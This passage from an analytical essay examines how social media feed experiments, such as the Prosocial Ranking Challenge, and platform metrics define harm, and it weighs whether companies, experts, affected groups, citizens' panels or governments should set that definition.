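*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that tested five alternative feeds side by side, shows how much depends on the choice of measure. The team recruited American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. A browser extension rearranged each person's feed before they saw it. The team contacted more than 250,000 people, and 9,386 kept the extension for at least a week. Each got either the platform's normal ranking or one of the five alternatives, which ran for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election.

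Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and moved down insults, threats and outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
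- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably like.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

Before starting, the team registered ten main outcomes, including affective polarisation, well-being, support for political violence, knowledge of the news, and experiences and time spent on the platforms. This prevents researchers from measuring many things and then reporting only the favourable results.

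The researchers measured affective polarisation, or dislike of the opposing political side, with four questions. People rated how warmly they felt towards each party's supporters, from 0 to 100 degrees, and how comfortable they were having friends on each side. For each pair of ratings, the researchers subtracted the rating for the other side from the rating for the person's own side, then averaged the two differences.

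Across all five alternatives, this index fell by 0.027 standard deviations and the gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray, Baker and colleagues note that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for decades, so the feeds undid roughly two and a half years of growth. But the reduction was less than 4 per cent of the average gap in their data, which was about 40 degrees. The 1.5-degree figure is less certain than the index because, taken alone, it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

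The index also has a content validity problem. Someone who gives her own party 80 degrees and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. If she becomes disillusioned with her own party and gives it 50, the gap halves, although she dislikes the other party as much as ever. Something like this may have happened in the experiment, where people became slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, though neither change was statistically significant alone.

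### The best feed depends on which outcome is the harm

The table gives the results for each ranking, with the first three columns of figures in standard deviations. A negative number means less polarisation in the first column, worse reported experiences in the second and lower well-being in the third. The last column gives the change in total minutes a day spent on the three services.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Experiences | Well-being | Time |
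|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.013 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.30 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.016 | −0.03 |
| All five | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.003 | −0.19 |

Which of the five did best depends on how harm is defined. *Add News* did best on polarisation, where it was one of only two with a statistically significant effect, but it was the worst for bad experiences on the platform. *Diverse Approval* did most to reduce the time people lose to their feeds. There is no evidence that any of the five affected well-being.

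A company could try to settle this by combining the outcomes, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each one. With equal weights, *Add News* did more harm than good, because its 0.068 loss on experiences is larger than its 0.044 reduction in polarisation. It did more good than harm only if a given change in polarisation matters more than about one and a half times as much as the same change in experiences. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* avoids this trade-off, since it reduced polarisation about as much without a significant loss on experiences. But the experiment could not statistically distinguish it from plain *Uprank Bridging*, so it would be rash to call either one better.

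The evidence that the feeds made experiences worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation. Even if the feeds had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time. A strict correction for ten tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.5 per cent. Of the two effects, only the worsening of experiences is significant at that threshold.

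It is less clear that the worse experiences were a harm. The index combined four questions, which asked whether people had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they thought bad for the world in the previous two weeks. An accurate report about a war could prompt a "yes" to the last two. Stray, Baker and colleagues don't know why *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* did badly, but they suggest that negative news is upsetting and that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted. In Feinberg's terms, sadness at true news is usually a hurt and not a harm. But *Add News* did not significantly improve people's ability to tell real headlines from false ones, so it is hard to justify the sadness on the grounds that it left them better informed.

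The null result on well-being comes from a survey that used five standard statements, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". The margin of error is narrow, from about −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations, but the fall in polarisation would fit inside it, so the feeds could have changed well-being by as much as they changed polarisation without anyone detecting it. We can also learn very little from an average over adults about a fourteen-year-old who is developing an eating disorder.

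Time spent is the outcome companies care about most. People shown the new feeds spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, where they averaged about three minutes a day on their computers. Stray, Baker and colleagues reasonably conclude that a platform can improve its feed without losing its audience. Not all five rankings increased time on X, though. *Diverse Approval* cut it by half a minute, and the combined figures are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings alone. Someone who thinks people already spend too long on X would see the extra time as a drawback of the new feeds.

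### Why other experiments seem to disagree

Earlier experiments with Meta on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), studied 23,377 users during the 2020 election. For three months, the researchers showed the treated group fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, reducing these from about 54 to 36 per cent of what they saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. But the experiment could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was less than a quarter of that size, so the two results are compatible.

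In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly. The chronological feed was therefore harmless if harm is measured by its effect on attitudes, but harmful if exposure to untrustworthy sources counts as a harm.

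Stray, Baker and colleagues describe the 1.5 degrees they found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues reported warmth towards the other party. Stray, Baker and colleagues reported the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which narrowed partly because people cooled towards their own.

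The result also depends on when researchers ask. In short surveys that Piccardi and colleagues placed inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100. In a survey after the experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they recalled feeling angry over the past week. A researcher would therefore report a clear benefit if they defined the harm as anger while scrolling, but not if they defined it as anger recalled later.

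The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues would have found no political effect if it had measured only affective polarisation and party loyalty. It also measured views on policies and current events, and found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Whether that is a harm is a political question. A conservative might say the algorithm corrected a bias, while a critic of any political persuasion might object to a company influencing opinion at all.

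Even leaving a platform altogether has mixed effects. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a French experiment in which people who deactivated their accounts had greater well-being, knew somewhat less about politics, and showed essentially no change in polarisation.

### Does dislike between parties endanger democracy?

Most people who worry about affective polarisation think it leads to something worse. Someone who despises the other party may excuse her own side for breaking the rules to keep that party out of power. Stray, Baker and colleagues cite research linking polarisation to intolerance, distrust, weaker support for democratic norms and, in some cases, violence. They acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars find limited evidence for this link. In one of the papers they cite, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood ask in the title whether affective polarisation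 undermines democratic norms, and answer "Maybe not".

The sceptics have a good case that people can dislike the other party without turning against democracy. A person can loathe that party and still think it should take office if it wins. Dislike can also be reasonable. If one party tried to overturn an election, a fall in hostility towards it would not be good evidence of democratic health. And if the link between dislike and anti-democratic views is weak, a company that made its users 1.5 degrees less polarised would have changed their feelings but done little to protect democracy.

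Support for partisan violence did not fall along with polarisation in the experiment. The estimate was a slight increase, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error rules out a fall as large as the one in polarisation, but not one half that size. This is some evidence against a tight link between polarisation and support for violence. It doesn't show what a much larger drop in hostility would do, or whether hostility matters more in a country where violence has already begun.

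One could still define affective polarisation as a harm in itself, because it damages friendships and family relationships. That definition is reasonable, but it requires evidence about how people get on with friends and relatives, and need not involve elections. A company that cites the danger to democracy when it announces a change, but uses the feeling thermometer to report success, should explain why it thinks thermometer scores are connected to that danger.

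### What the labels "bridging" and "toxic" assume

These experiments use constructs to rank posts as well as to measure outcomes, because software has to measure something about each post to rearrange a feed. "Bridging" had two definitions within the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The two Uprank rankings used classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit to score how people wrote. *Diverse Approval* had a language model rate how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post, and it accepted posts that scored at least 3 out of 5 with both.

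A sarcastic joke about how useless Congress is could pass the second test and fail the first, and a gentle personal story defending abortion could do the reverse. Neither test measures whether a post brought anyone together, and *Diverse Approval* did not systematically validate its bridging scores. Such validation is possible, since *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains how the usual tests of construct validity apply to language models used as judges.

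A classifier can also agree well with human labels and still measure the wrong thing. Jigsaw's classifier for "nuance" scored 0.88 on its test data, meaning it would rank a nuanced comment above one without nuance 88 per cent of the time. Stray, Baker and colleagues dropped it after finding that it was mostly picking out long comments. They kept the classifier for "affinity", even though it had scored slightly lower, at 0.86.

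Calling a post "toxic" involves judgments about how people should argue, even though the word sounds factual. The ranking took away points for toxicity, insults, threats, attacks on someone's identity, stereotyping, fearmongering and moral outrage. Jigsaw defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration at those who seem to violate the author's ethical values. That definition would cover a bully's post as well as a woman's description of how her employer cheated her. The team had already removed the classifiers for profanity and sexual content because those classifiers flagged too many constructive comments.

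A ranking that uses these labels to calm political arguments could easily promote the more dangerous of the diet videos. A dietitian who warns that a ten-day fast can damage the heart might lose points for fearmongering. A cheerful woman who says the same fast changed her life could gain points for telling a personal story and showing compassion to others who are struggling.

Combining several labels raises the problem of adding up indicators again. Piccardi and colleagues had a language model check each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and distrust of other people, and counted a post as harmful if it had at least four. A post that called for violence but had none of the other features would therefore not have counted, while one that was hostile, distrustful, opposed to compromise and unfair with the facts would have.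 With this cut-off, about a third of the political posts that participants saw before the intervention counted as harmful. A cut-off of one feature would have included at least as many, and the data don't show which cut-off is right.

### Counting broken rules and counting bad experiences

Companies usually report harm as prevalence, the share of viewed content that breaks their rules, so their rules define what counts as harm. The alternative is to ask people what happened to them, and at Instagram the two methods gave very different impressions.

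Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and later returned as a consultant. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that his child had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram. In notes he gave the Senate, he explains that he and his colleagues created the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) to help employees understand what users were going through (Bejar, 2023).

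An internal Instagram presentation (2024), made public through a court case, explains why the company ran the BEEF survey in June and July 2021. Its existing tracking, TRIPS, "focuses on policy-violating experiences, but there are additional causes of bad experiences". The survey covered almost 240,000 users and 22 kinds of harm, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. Fortune (2023) reported that 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. This figure corrected a higher one that the researchers had first published, according to Bejar's testimony as quoted by Rappler.

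The two methods give different numbers partly because they use different definitions. Bejar told reporters that sending a child vulgar sexual messages did not necessarily break Instagram's rules, so a count of broken rules could miss them. But the numbers would differ even with a shared definition, because one method counts views and the other counts people. Suppose one view in every thousand breaks the rules, and a teenager sees 200 posts a day. If the bad posts are spread evenly, about 75 per cent of such teenagers will see at least one in a week. A company could therefore report a prevalence of 0.1 per cent while three quarters of its young users reported a bad experience, and both figures would be accurate.

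Meta's spokesman Andy Stone, quoted in *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), called it "absurd" to suggest that the company saw a conflict between surveys and prevalence metrics, and said it acted on both. He also said that the survey had not precisely defined an unwanted advance. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" when asked in a 2025 deposition about a finding that 19 per cent of young teenagers had seen unwanted nude images, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026).

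Ofcom, the British communications regulator, warns in its research on online harms that survey respondents choose whether to take part, remember imperfectly and decide what to disclose. People who have had bad experiences may also be more likely to answer. These weaknesses are reasons to check a survey against other evidence, but a count of broken rules is a poor check because it measures something else. Probably only the person who received an advance can say whether it was unwanted.

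Another weakness of prevalence is that the company can change it by changing the rules. Meta loosened its policy on hateful conduct in January 2025 and later reported that violating content had "largely remained unchanged for most problem areas". The campaign group GLAAD objected that the company's figures came only from internal data, and published a survey of users. One in six respondents said they had been the target of gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms, as 404 Media reported. The survey was far from neutral, since it asked people how well they felt the "new policy changes protect you". But Meta's figure could not show how the change affected users either, because an insult that the rules no longer forbid drops out of the count even though the person who receives it is no better off.

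For the user who keeps watching weight-loss videos, both counts could easily be zero. None of the videos breaks a rule, and if a survey asked about bad experiences, she might say she'd had none, because she likes the videos. A researcher would have to ask her about meals, sleep and friends instead.

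## Who is entitled to say what counts as harm

Someone has to decide whether meals, sleep and friends are the right things to ask the user about, and how bad her answers must be before the app changes her feed. A product manager at the company has the power to make both decisions, and a psychologist who has treated eating disorders for twenty years would probably make them better. But neither the manager's power nor the psychologist's expertise gives them the right to decide for everyone who uses the app.

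Power here is the ability to put a definition into effect, and expertise is knowledge of what a feed does to people. Authority is the standing to settle a definition for others, so that they have a reason to accept it even if they would have chosen differently. For example, a referee has authority over a football match even when a spectator with a better view is right about an offside call, while a gambler who bribes the referee has power over the result but no authority.

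In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar separates three questions about the power of online platform companies: what ends it serves, how they exercise it, and whether they are the right ones to hold it. A company could do well on the first two by limiting diet videos for good reasons, publishing the limit and applying it evenly. That would not settle whether the company should be the one to set the limit.

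### Why authority matters more when there is no answer to find

If a question has an answer, we can judge a procedure by how often it reaches that answer. John Rawls's example in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is a criminal trial. The defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so a trial that convicts an innocent person has gone wrong even if everyone followed the rules. Rawls contrasts this with a fair bet, where nobody deserves to win beforehand and the result is fair only because the game was fair.

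Whether forty diet videos a week lead girls to skip meals has a correct answer, as does whether a defendant committed a crime. Whether the limit should be three or four may be more like the outcome of a bet, which is fair only if the procedure was fair. If so, no fact makes three correct, and a company asked by a parent why it chose three can only explain who had a say, what they knew, and whether those who lost can raise the matter again. Saying that a product manager thought three felt about right would be a poor explanation, even though three may be as good a number as any.

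A fair procedure can justify a choice only among the options that the evidence leaves open. For example, a decision to show children forty starvation videos a week would be wrong even if it came from a fair vote.

If no answer is better than another, a coin flip is probably as fair as an assembly, and much cheaper, for choosing between three and four videos. The case for a coin flip is weaker when the choice is about how much body image matters compared with freedom, because people who lose such a decision want to know that somebody heard their reasons and will be held accountable for the result.

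People also disagree about which procedures are fair. Parents might want a vote of parents, and teenagers a vote of users. If choosing a procedure always required another fair procedure, nobody could start. In practice, people rely on existing procedures, such as elections and juries, and keep the results open to revision. This is untidy, but it gives the losing side more assurance than a company's word would.

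### Companies

The company can argue as follows:

1. It built the app and owns it, and nobody has to use it.
2. Whoever owns a place that people can freely enter and leave may set its rules, as a club does.
3. So the company may decide what counts as harm on its app.

The first premise is doubtful for a user whose friends make all their plans on the app, and it doesn't apply to her younger brother, who has never opened the app but picks up her ideas about food. The company also earns money from attention, so it has a conflict of interest when it defines harm.

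The company could reply that somebody has to apply a definition of harm to millions of new videos a day, and nobody else can. Johnson and Kertai (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, make a related case for light regulation in *Comments to Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security*. They urge lawmakers not to ban or discourage personalised recommendation but to help users shape what they see and to support independent research. These are good reasons to leave the daily work to companies, but being the only one able to apply a definition doesn't entitle a company to choose it.

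### Experts

The argument for experts starts from knowledge:

1. Whether a feed harms people depends on what it does to their health, sleep and relationships.
2. Psychologists, doctors and social scientists know most about those effects.
3. So they should decide what counts as harm.

Giving experts the authority to define harm assumes that whoever knows most about an effect should also decide how much of it is acceptable. Ravi Iyer, a researcher who used to work at Meta, told a UK Parliament committee that in one study about 20 per cent of children said they saw content that made them feel worse about themselves. He also said that Meta's own studies had linked features such as like counts to more negative social comparison. An expert can establish both points, but whether 20 per cent is too many and what people should give up to reduce it are different questions. The philosopher David Estlund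 uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone is in charge because she knows best.

Experts can't easily report the facts and leave the values to others, as Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Several groups of pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and they counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were borderline. Calling a borderline case cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while calling it benign makes harmful exposure to dioxin more likely. The slides alone don't settle the matter, so a pathologist has to consider which mistake would be worse. A researcher who labels borderline diet videos has to do the same.

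A little arithmetic shows the effect. Let *p* be the probability that diet videos make a certain group ill, *a* the cost of limiting them if they are harmless, and *b* the cost of leaving them alone if they are harmful. Limiting them is the better bet if

p × b > (1 − p) × a, or p > a / (a + b)

If leaving harmful videos alone is nine times as bad as limiting harmless ones, limiting videos is justified once the probability that they are harmful (*p*) passes 10 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* must pass 50 per cent. Two psychologists who both put *p* at 30 per cent could therefore agree about the evidence but disagree about whether there is enough of it to act, because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

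The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in the 1950s that scientists should report *p* and let others choose *a* and *b*. Douglas answers that scientists have already made many such choices by the time they have a *p* to report, as the pathologists had. She would let values affect how much proof a scientist asks for, but she would not let them count as proof. On her view, a psychologist who hates diet culture may issue a warning sooner than her colleagues, but she must not leave the girls who stayed well out of her analysis.

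Well-being makes this harder still because the word contains a view about what is good for people. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), Anna Alexandrova calls hypotheses that include such words "mixed claims". "Diet videos lower well-being" would be one. She thinks science can still study them objectively if researchers state their value judgments, check whether people dispute them, and consult those concerned where they do. She, Mark Fabian and others later developed a definition of thriving with the British anti-poverty charity Turn2us and people who had been through financial hardship.

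Stray and colleagues drew on a narrower group for their list of values for recommenders. They started with four existing lists, added some items, and asked about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a network of companies, universities, media organisations and charities, to rate and discuss the result. The list is a sensible checklist, and they didn't present it as universal, but they didn't choose any participants because a feed had made them ill.

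### Affected groups

People who have been harmed, or easily could be, have a claim of their own:

1. People who have lived through a harm know things about it that outsiders miss.
2. People should have a say in decisions that put their important interests at risk.
3. So those whom a feed may harm should help to define harm.

*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that supports the first premise. Recommenders have trouble distinguishing between videos about recovering from an eating disorder and videos that promote one, so someone in recovery may watch the first kind, be shown the second and relapse. An engineer might file both under "eating disorders" and never see a problem that someone who had had an eating disorder would spot at once.

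The affected groups are harder to identify. *De-centering the (Traditional) user* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) lists six kinds of stakeholder, all of which appear in the running example. The user receives the recommendations, and the dietitian provides some of the items. A nutritionist whose recipes the dietitian adapts is upstream, and the younger brother is downstream. The company runs the system, and the health service, which treats the girls who become ill, is a third party.

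Members of the same group also disagree. Some people who have recovered from an eating disorder want diet videos gone, while others resent the idea that they can't cope with them, so whoever chooses the speakers can largely determine which view is heard. Even if the group agreed, its rule would affect others, such as the woman preparing for surgery, who might need the videos it wants to limit. But the argument is only that affected people should have a share in the decision. They can report harms that others have missed and identify problems in a draft definition, while somebody with a wider mandate decides whether to adopt it.

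### Designing a recommender with the people it affects

Ekstrand and colleagues describe how companies usually work: designers think of an improvement, try it on old data, perhaps show it to a few users, and run an A/B test. Users take part mainly as evaluators, usually without knowing it, because the company judges the change by their clicks. If the aim is to do good for society, the designers' own idea of good will decide what the team builds.

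One proposal is to form a joint team of designers, users, people who post and others the system affects. Early members would point out who was missing. The team would first define the problem, without assuming that a recommender was the answer. It would then help design the system, including the objective function, the data it may use and the rules for opting out. It would also choose the measures of success, interpret the results and keep reviewing the system after launch.

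Participatory design began in Scandinavia, where researchers helped trade unions influence the technology their members had to use. Ekstrand and colleagues care about how much power participants have, as well as whether they attend. Sliders give a user some power within a feed that others have designed, while a vote on whether to launch the feed would give her power over the design. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a spectrum with four levels, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

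| Level | What participants do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions when asked | Teenagers tell a focus group what they think of diet videos |
| Involvement | Contribute to some decisions | They help to revise the company's draft limit |
| Participation | Guide the design and can set its agenda | They suggest a weekly limit when the company had planned only a warning label |
| Co-production | Have an equal say over goals and outcomes | The feed can't launch unless they agree that it passed its tests |

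Much of this is still a plan. Ekstrand and colleagues describe one project in which researchers interviewed employees of Kiva, a microlending site, about fairness, and another in which people who provide content on social media and dating sites discussed designers' measures of fairness and tried to formalise their own. These projects are much closer to consultation than to co-production, so there is little evidence yet of how a large recommender would work if its users had an equal say.

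Critics of participatory design complain of "participation-washing", in which a company holds one workshop on designs it has already finished and then says it listened, and Ekstrand and colleagues share the complaint. One way to detect tokenism is to ask whether the company would have launched on the same day even if the participants had said no, in which case they had no real power.

A team of twenty also can't represent a billion users. Ekstrand and colleagues would start with small systems, such as one that helps teachers find reading for their classes, and expect global designs to grow out of many local ones. That approach seems right for the teachers, who know the curriculum and their pupils. For a global video app, somebody would still have to combine the local designs. The parents, teenagers and dietitians whose votes formed a cycle would be no closer to agreeing.

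Money is the smaller obstacle, since a large company could easily afford to pay twenty people for a few days a month. Some researchers have tried to avoid even that expense by using AI models in place of participants, but Ekstrand and colleagues reject this because it abandons the aim of including people. The larger obstacle is the loss of control, because a company that gave teenagers an equal say over launches might have to scrap a profitable feed. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with profit but call it "an ongoing discussion". This is the weakest part of their case because they don't explain why a company would agree.

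### What happened when Ireland asked young people

Comhairle na nÓg's *The National Youth Assembly on Youth Online Health 2025* (2025) records a real attempt to involve an affected group. On 9 July 2025, 51 young delegates met in Dublin to advise a government taskforce on harms from online activity. Thirteen young people had helped design the day. The delegates discussed invented characters, voted on proposals, chose topics and drafted recommendations.

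The delegates voted 28 to 21 in favour of banning social media for under-16s, with the undecided counted among the 21, although many preferred a lower age or better education. They voted 47 to 2 for stronger rules on online advertising. The taskforce had picked two topics in advance, healthy online spaces and language that engages young people. The delegates added four more, including body image, and told the taskforce that language shouldn't be such a high priority. The taskforce had apparently misjudged how much language mattered to the delegates, which is good evidence for consulting them.

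On body image, the delegates wanted platforms to flag or hide edited and potentially unhealthy content for younger viewers, and a ban on targeting young users with adverts for things like diets and shapewear. The Online Health Taskforce (2025) published these requests in September. Its chair called the assembly's recommendations "essential" to its work, but the report describes the Taskforce's recommendations as its "own conclusions". The Taskforce agreed with the delegates about age checks and called for action on recommenders that show children harmful content, but none of its ten operational recommendations mentions body image or diet adverts.

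This exercise was more than token, because the delegates changed the agenda and two young people sat on the taskforce, but the taskforce kept the power to decide. The delegates came largely through youth councils and youth organisations, and a fourteen-year-old who spends her evenings alone with diet videos is unlikely to belong to one. Researchers might reach her by going to where young people already are. In *I love it, but I hate it* (Hollis and Jupp Kina, 2026), young people worked as peer researchers and led some of the discussions.

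### The wider public

The public's claim rests on equality rather than on special knowledge or special risk:

1. A definition of harm for a service this large affects how a whole society talks, eats and votes.
2. When such a decision has no discoverable answer, everyone who must live with it should have an equal say.
3. So the public should settle the definition.

If the public voted on what counts as harm, most voters would never have thought about ranking systems and would have no reason to study them for the sake of one vote in millions. A majority could also impose its tastes on others by classing videos as harmful merely because it dislikes them. To address the first problem, supporters of citizens' assemblies propose choosing a small group at random, as with a jury, and giving it time and evidence. The Behavioural Insights Team, a policy consultancy, argues that such an assembly's decisions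 would be more legitimate and that users would be more likely to respect them.

BIT tested the idea with Meta between February and April 2022, in three online assemblies with 257 Facebook users in Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. Participants considered what Meta should do about climate posts that might mislead people but contain no false claim that fact-checkers could debunk. After expert briefings and group discussions, they voted on four options: inform users (for example, with a label), reduce the spread of the posts, ban them, or do nothing.

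BIT reports that all three assemblies put informing users first. Participants generally opposed ranking the posts lower because they thought it would reduce discussion. In a ranking system, that would mean giving these posts a harm weight at or near zero.

This result is too weak to rely on heavily. With about 50 people per country, the vote share in any one country could easily be off by 14 percentage points, even with perfect sampling. Meta also chose the question. BIT admits that it did not tell participants how well each option was likely to work, so they rejected lower ranking without evidence of what it would do.

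Meta at first refused to say what the assemblies had decided, according to Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*. Meta later told BIT that it had used lessons from the assemblies in its efforts to inform people, such as a tool for attaching climate information to comments. This fits what the participants wanted, but some of the efforts Meta listed, such as its Climate Science Center, continued existing work, so it is hard to tell what the assemblies changed.

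In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace outside fact-checkers with notes written by users, starting in the United States. The Daily Climate's *Meta ends climate fact-checking, will rely on users to counter misinformation* reports climate experts' fears about the decision. By July, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2025), Meta covered climate disinformation only under its general rules on misinformation. Neither change strictly overturned the assemblies' vote, which was about posts that fact-checkers could not debunk. But Meta could change its approach to misleading content without asking the people it had brought together to advise on it.

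In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, Harris (2022) announced a larger Meta forum on bullying in virtual worlds, called its recommendations "non-binding", and promised only to publish them with a response. Meta credits that forum with a direct role in one product change, a tool that detects abusive speech and can mute it. Its forums since then have been about generative AI, with samples of 1,545 people in 2023, 887 in 2024 and 503 in 2025, and none has covered how to rank a feed.

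Taiwan's government went further. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an online meeting on 23 March 2024 in which 447 citizens discussed false information and deepfakes, including whether platforms should regulate themselves. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says that more than 85 per cent of participants were happy with a set of measures on fraudulent adverts and the rest could live with them. Tang also says that the measures became law and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025.

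The person reporting this success ran the ministry responsible, and the fall may have had other causes. Digital practitioners also made up 12 of the 44 discussion groups, according to Participedia, a public database of such events, which is far more than their share of the population. Still, the government acted on what the participants said. It may have helped that nearly everyone considers it harmful to steal someone's savings with a fake video. The Taiwanese participants had to choose remedies for a recognised harm, whereas a panel on diet videos would first have to agree that the videos were harmful.

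A citizens' panel would need more than an afternoon to decide what counts as harm. The Tyee (2026) describes a Canadian assembly in which 42 randomly chosen people spent over 40 hours on false information and harmful speech online and agreed on 43 recommendations, including a legal duty of care for platforms. But nobody elected those people or can vote them out, so it would be odd if their conclusions automatically bound everyone else. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes a compromise used in Ireland, where a parliamentary committee considers an assembly's recommendations and reports on them to the government. A company could also commit itself beforehand, using a template in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) that has organisers state what the authority has promised to do with the results.

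### Elected government

Governments can point to elections:

1. Only a body that voters can remove and courts can check may force a rule on people who reject it.
2. A definition of harm that every company must follow is such a rule.
3. So elected government should set any binding definition.

A government with the power to define harm could abuse it. Ministers might decide that videos of protests harm young people and require apps to rank those videos lower. This would be much harder to notice than a ban, because people could still find them by searching. Elections give little protection to the people most at risk, since a fourteen-year-old can't vote. An app used in a hundred countries would also face a hundred definitions of harm, some written by unelected governments.

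The usual reply is to limit what the government may define. A legislature could require companies to measure and reduce eating disorders among their young users, or forbid them to promote crash diets to children, without letting a minister choose which videos people see. An independent regulator could apply the rule, and courts could strike it down. This is convincing where judges are independent, but much less so elsewhere. It also leaves much undecided, because a law against promoting "harmful" diets to children would still need somebody to decide which diets are harmful.

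### Dividing the authority

No single group has a good case for deciding everything about harm, so one option is to divide the work. Experts would establish the effects of a feed, the public would decide how much harm to accept, and users would adjust their own feeds within those limits.

Suppose experts had run the imaginary trial of diet videos and found that the share of girls who regularly skip meals rises steadily from 4 per cent at no videos a week to 12 per cent at forty. The share would be 4.6 per cent at three videos a week and 6 per cent at ten, a difference of 14 girls in every thousand. A citizens' panel could consider whether the freedom to watch seven more videos was worth that increase, and advise parliament. It might recommend a limit of three a week for under-16s and no limit for adults. A girl under 16 could still ask for none, and an adult could set any limit she liked.

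This is much better than the way Meta's climate assemblies worked, because the panel would know what trade-offs it was making. It would also give users a real choice. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) collects proposals that could help, such as letting people instruct their feeds in plain language and letting communities publish their own feeds. It also proposes a daily vote on temporary priorities such as local news, but that would be a poor way to set limits on harm, because a limit that protects children shouldn't depend on who voted that day. The campaign group Teach Us Consent would go further and let people decide whether to have a recommendation feed at all, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026).

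The division starts to fail with the experts, because they would have to make value judgments too. No such trial exists, so they would have to estimate the curve from weaker evidence, and their estimate would depend partly on which mistake they feared more. They would also have to decide how many missed meals count as "regularly". The panel would then set a threshold on a scale that already reflected some of the experts' values. Alexandrova's remedy would help, because the panel could see those judgments and ask the experts for figures based on different ones.

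The company would also keep more power than the division suggests. Its engineers would decide what counts as a diet video when they trained a classifier to enforce the limit of three. If they defined it narrowly, a girl might see three videos a week that the classifier labelled as diet videos and thirty others about getting thin. The panel could check this only if the company published examples of what it counted, and people who had recovered from eating disorders would be well placed to review them.

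A threshold also applies to a whole group, so it may fail to protect one person in it. Three videos a week could be too many for a girl who has already stopped eating lunch. To protect her, the app would have to infer that she was ill and then restrict her more than her healthy classmates. Experts could say how accurate the inference would be, and the panel could set a general rule about privacy, but she would also have an obvious claim to be asked. If she is ill, though, her answer may be a symptom of the illness. If an adult with an eating disorder uses her freedom to remove every limit, that choice may be a symptom too.

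The user who gave up nursing for fitness is a healthy adult, so the experts have no illness to report and the panel's limit doesn't apply to her. This division of authority leaves her to choose her own settings, and she would now choose them using values that a year of diet videos helped to give her.

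## What regulators and juries have decided

No country divides the authority to define harm that neatly. But in 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, accused TikTok and Meta of failing to deal with the harm their feeds might do, and a jury in Los Angeles found that Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman. The Commission was applying a law meant to protect a whole population, while the jurors had to decide what had happened to one person.

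### How the Digital Services Act divides the work

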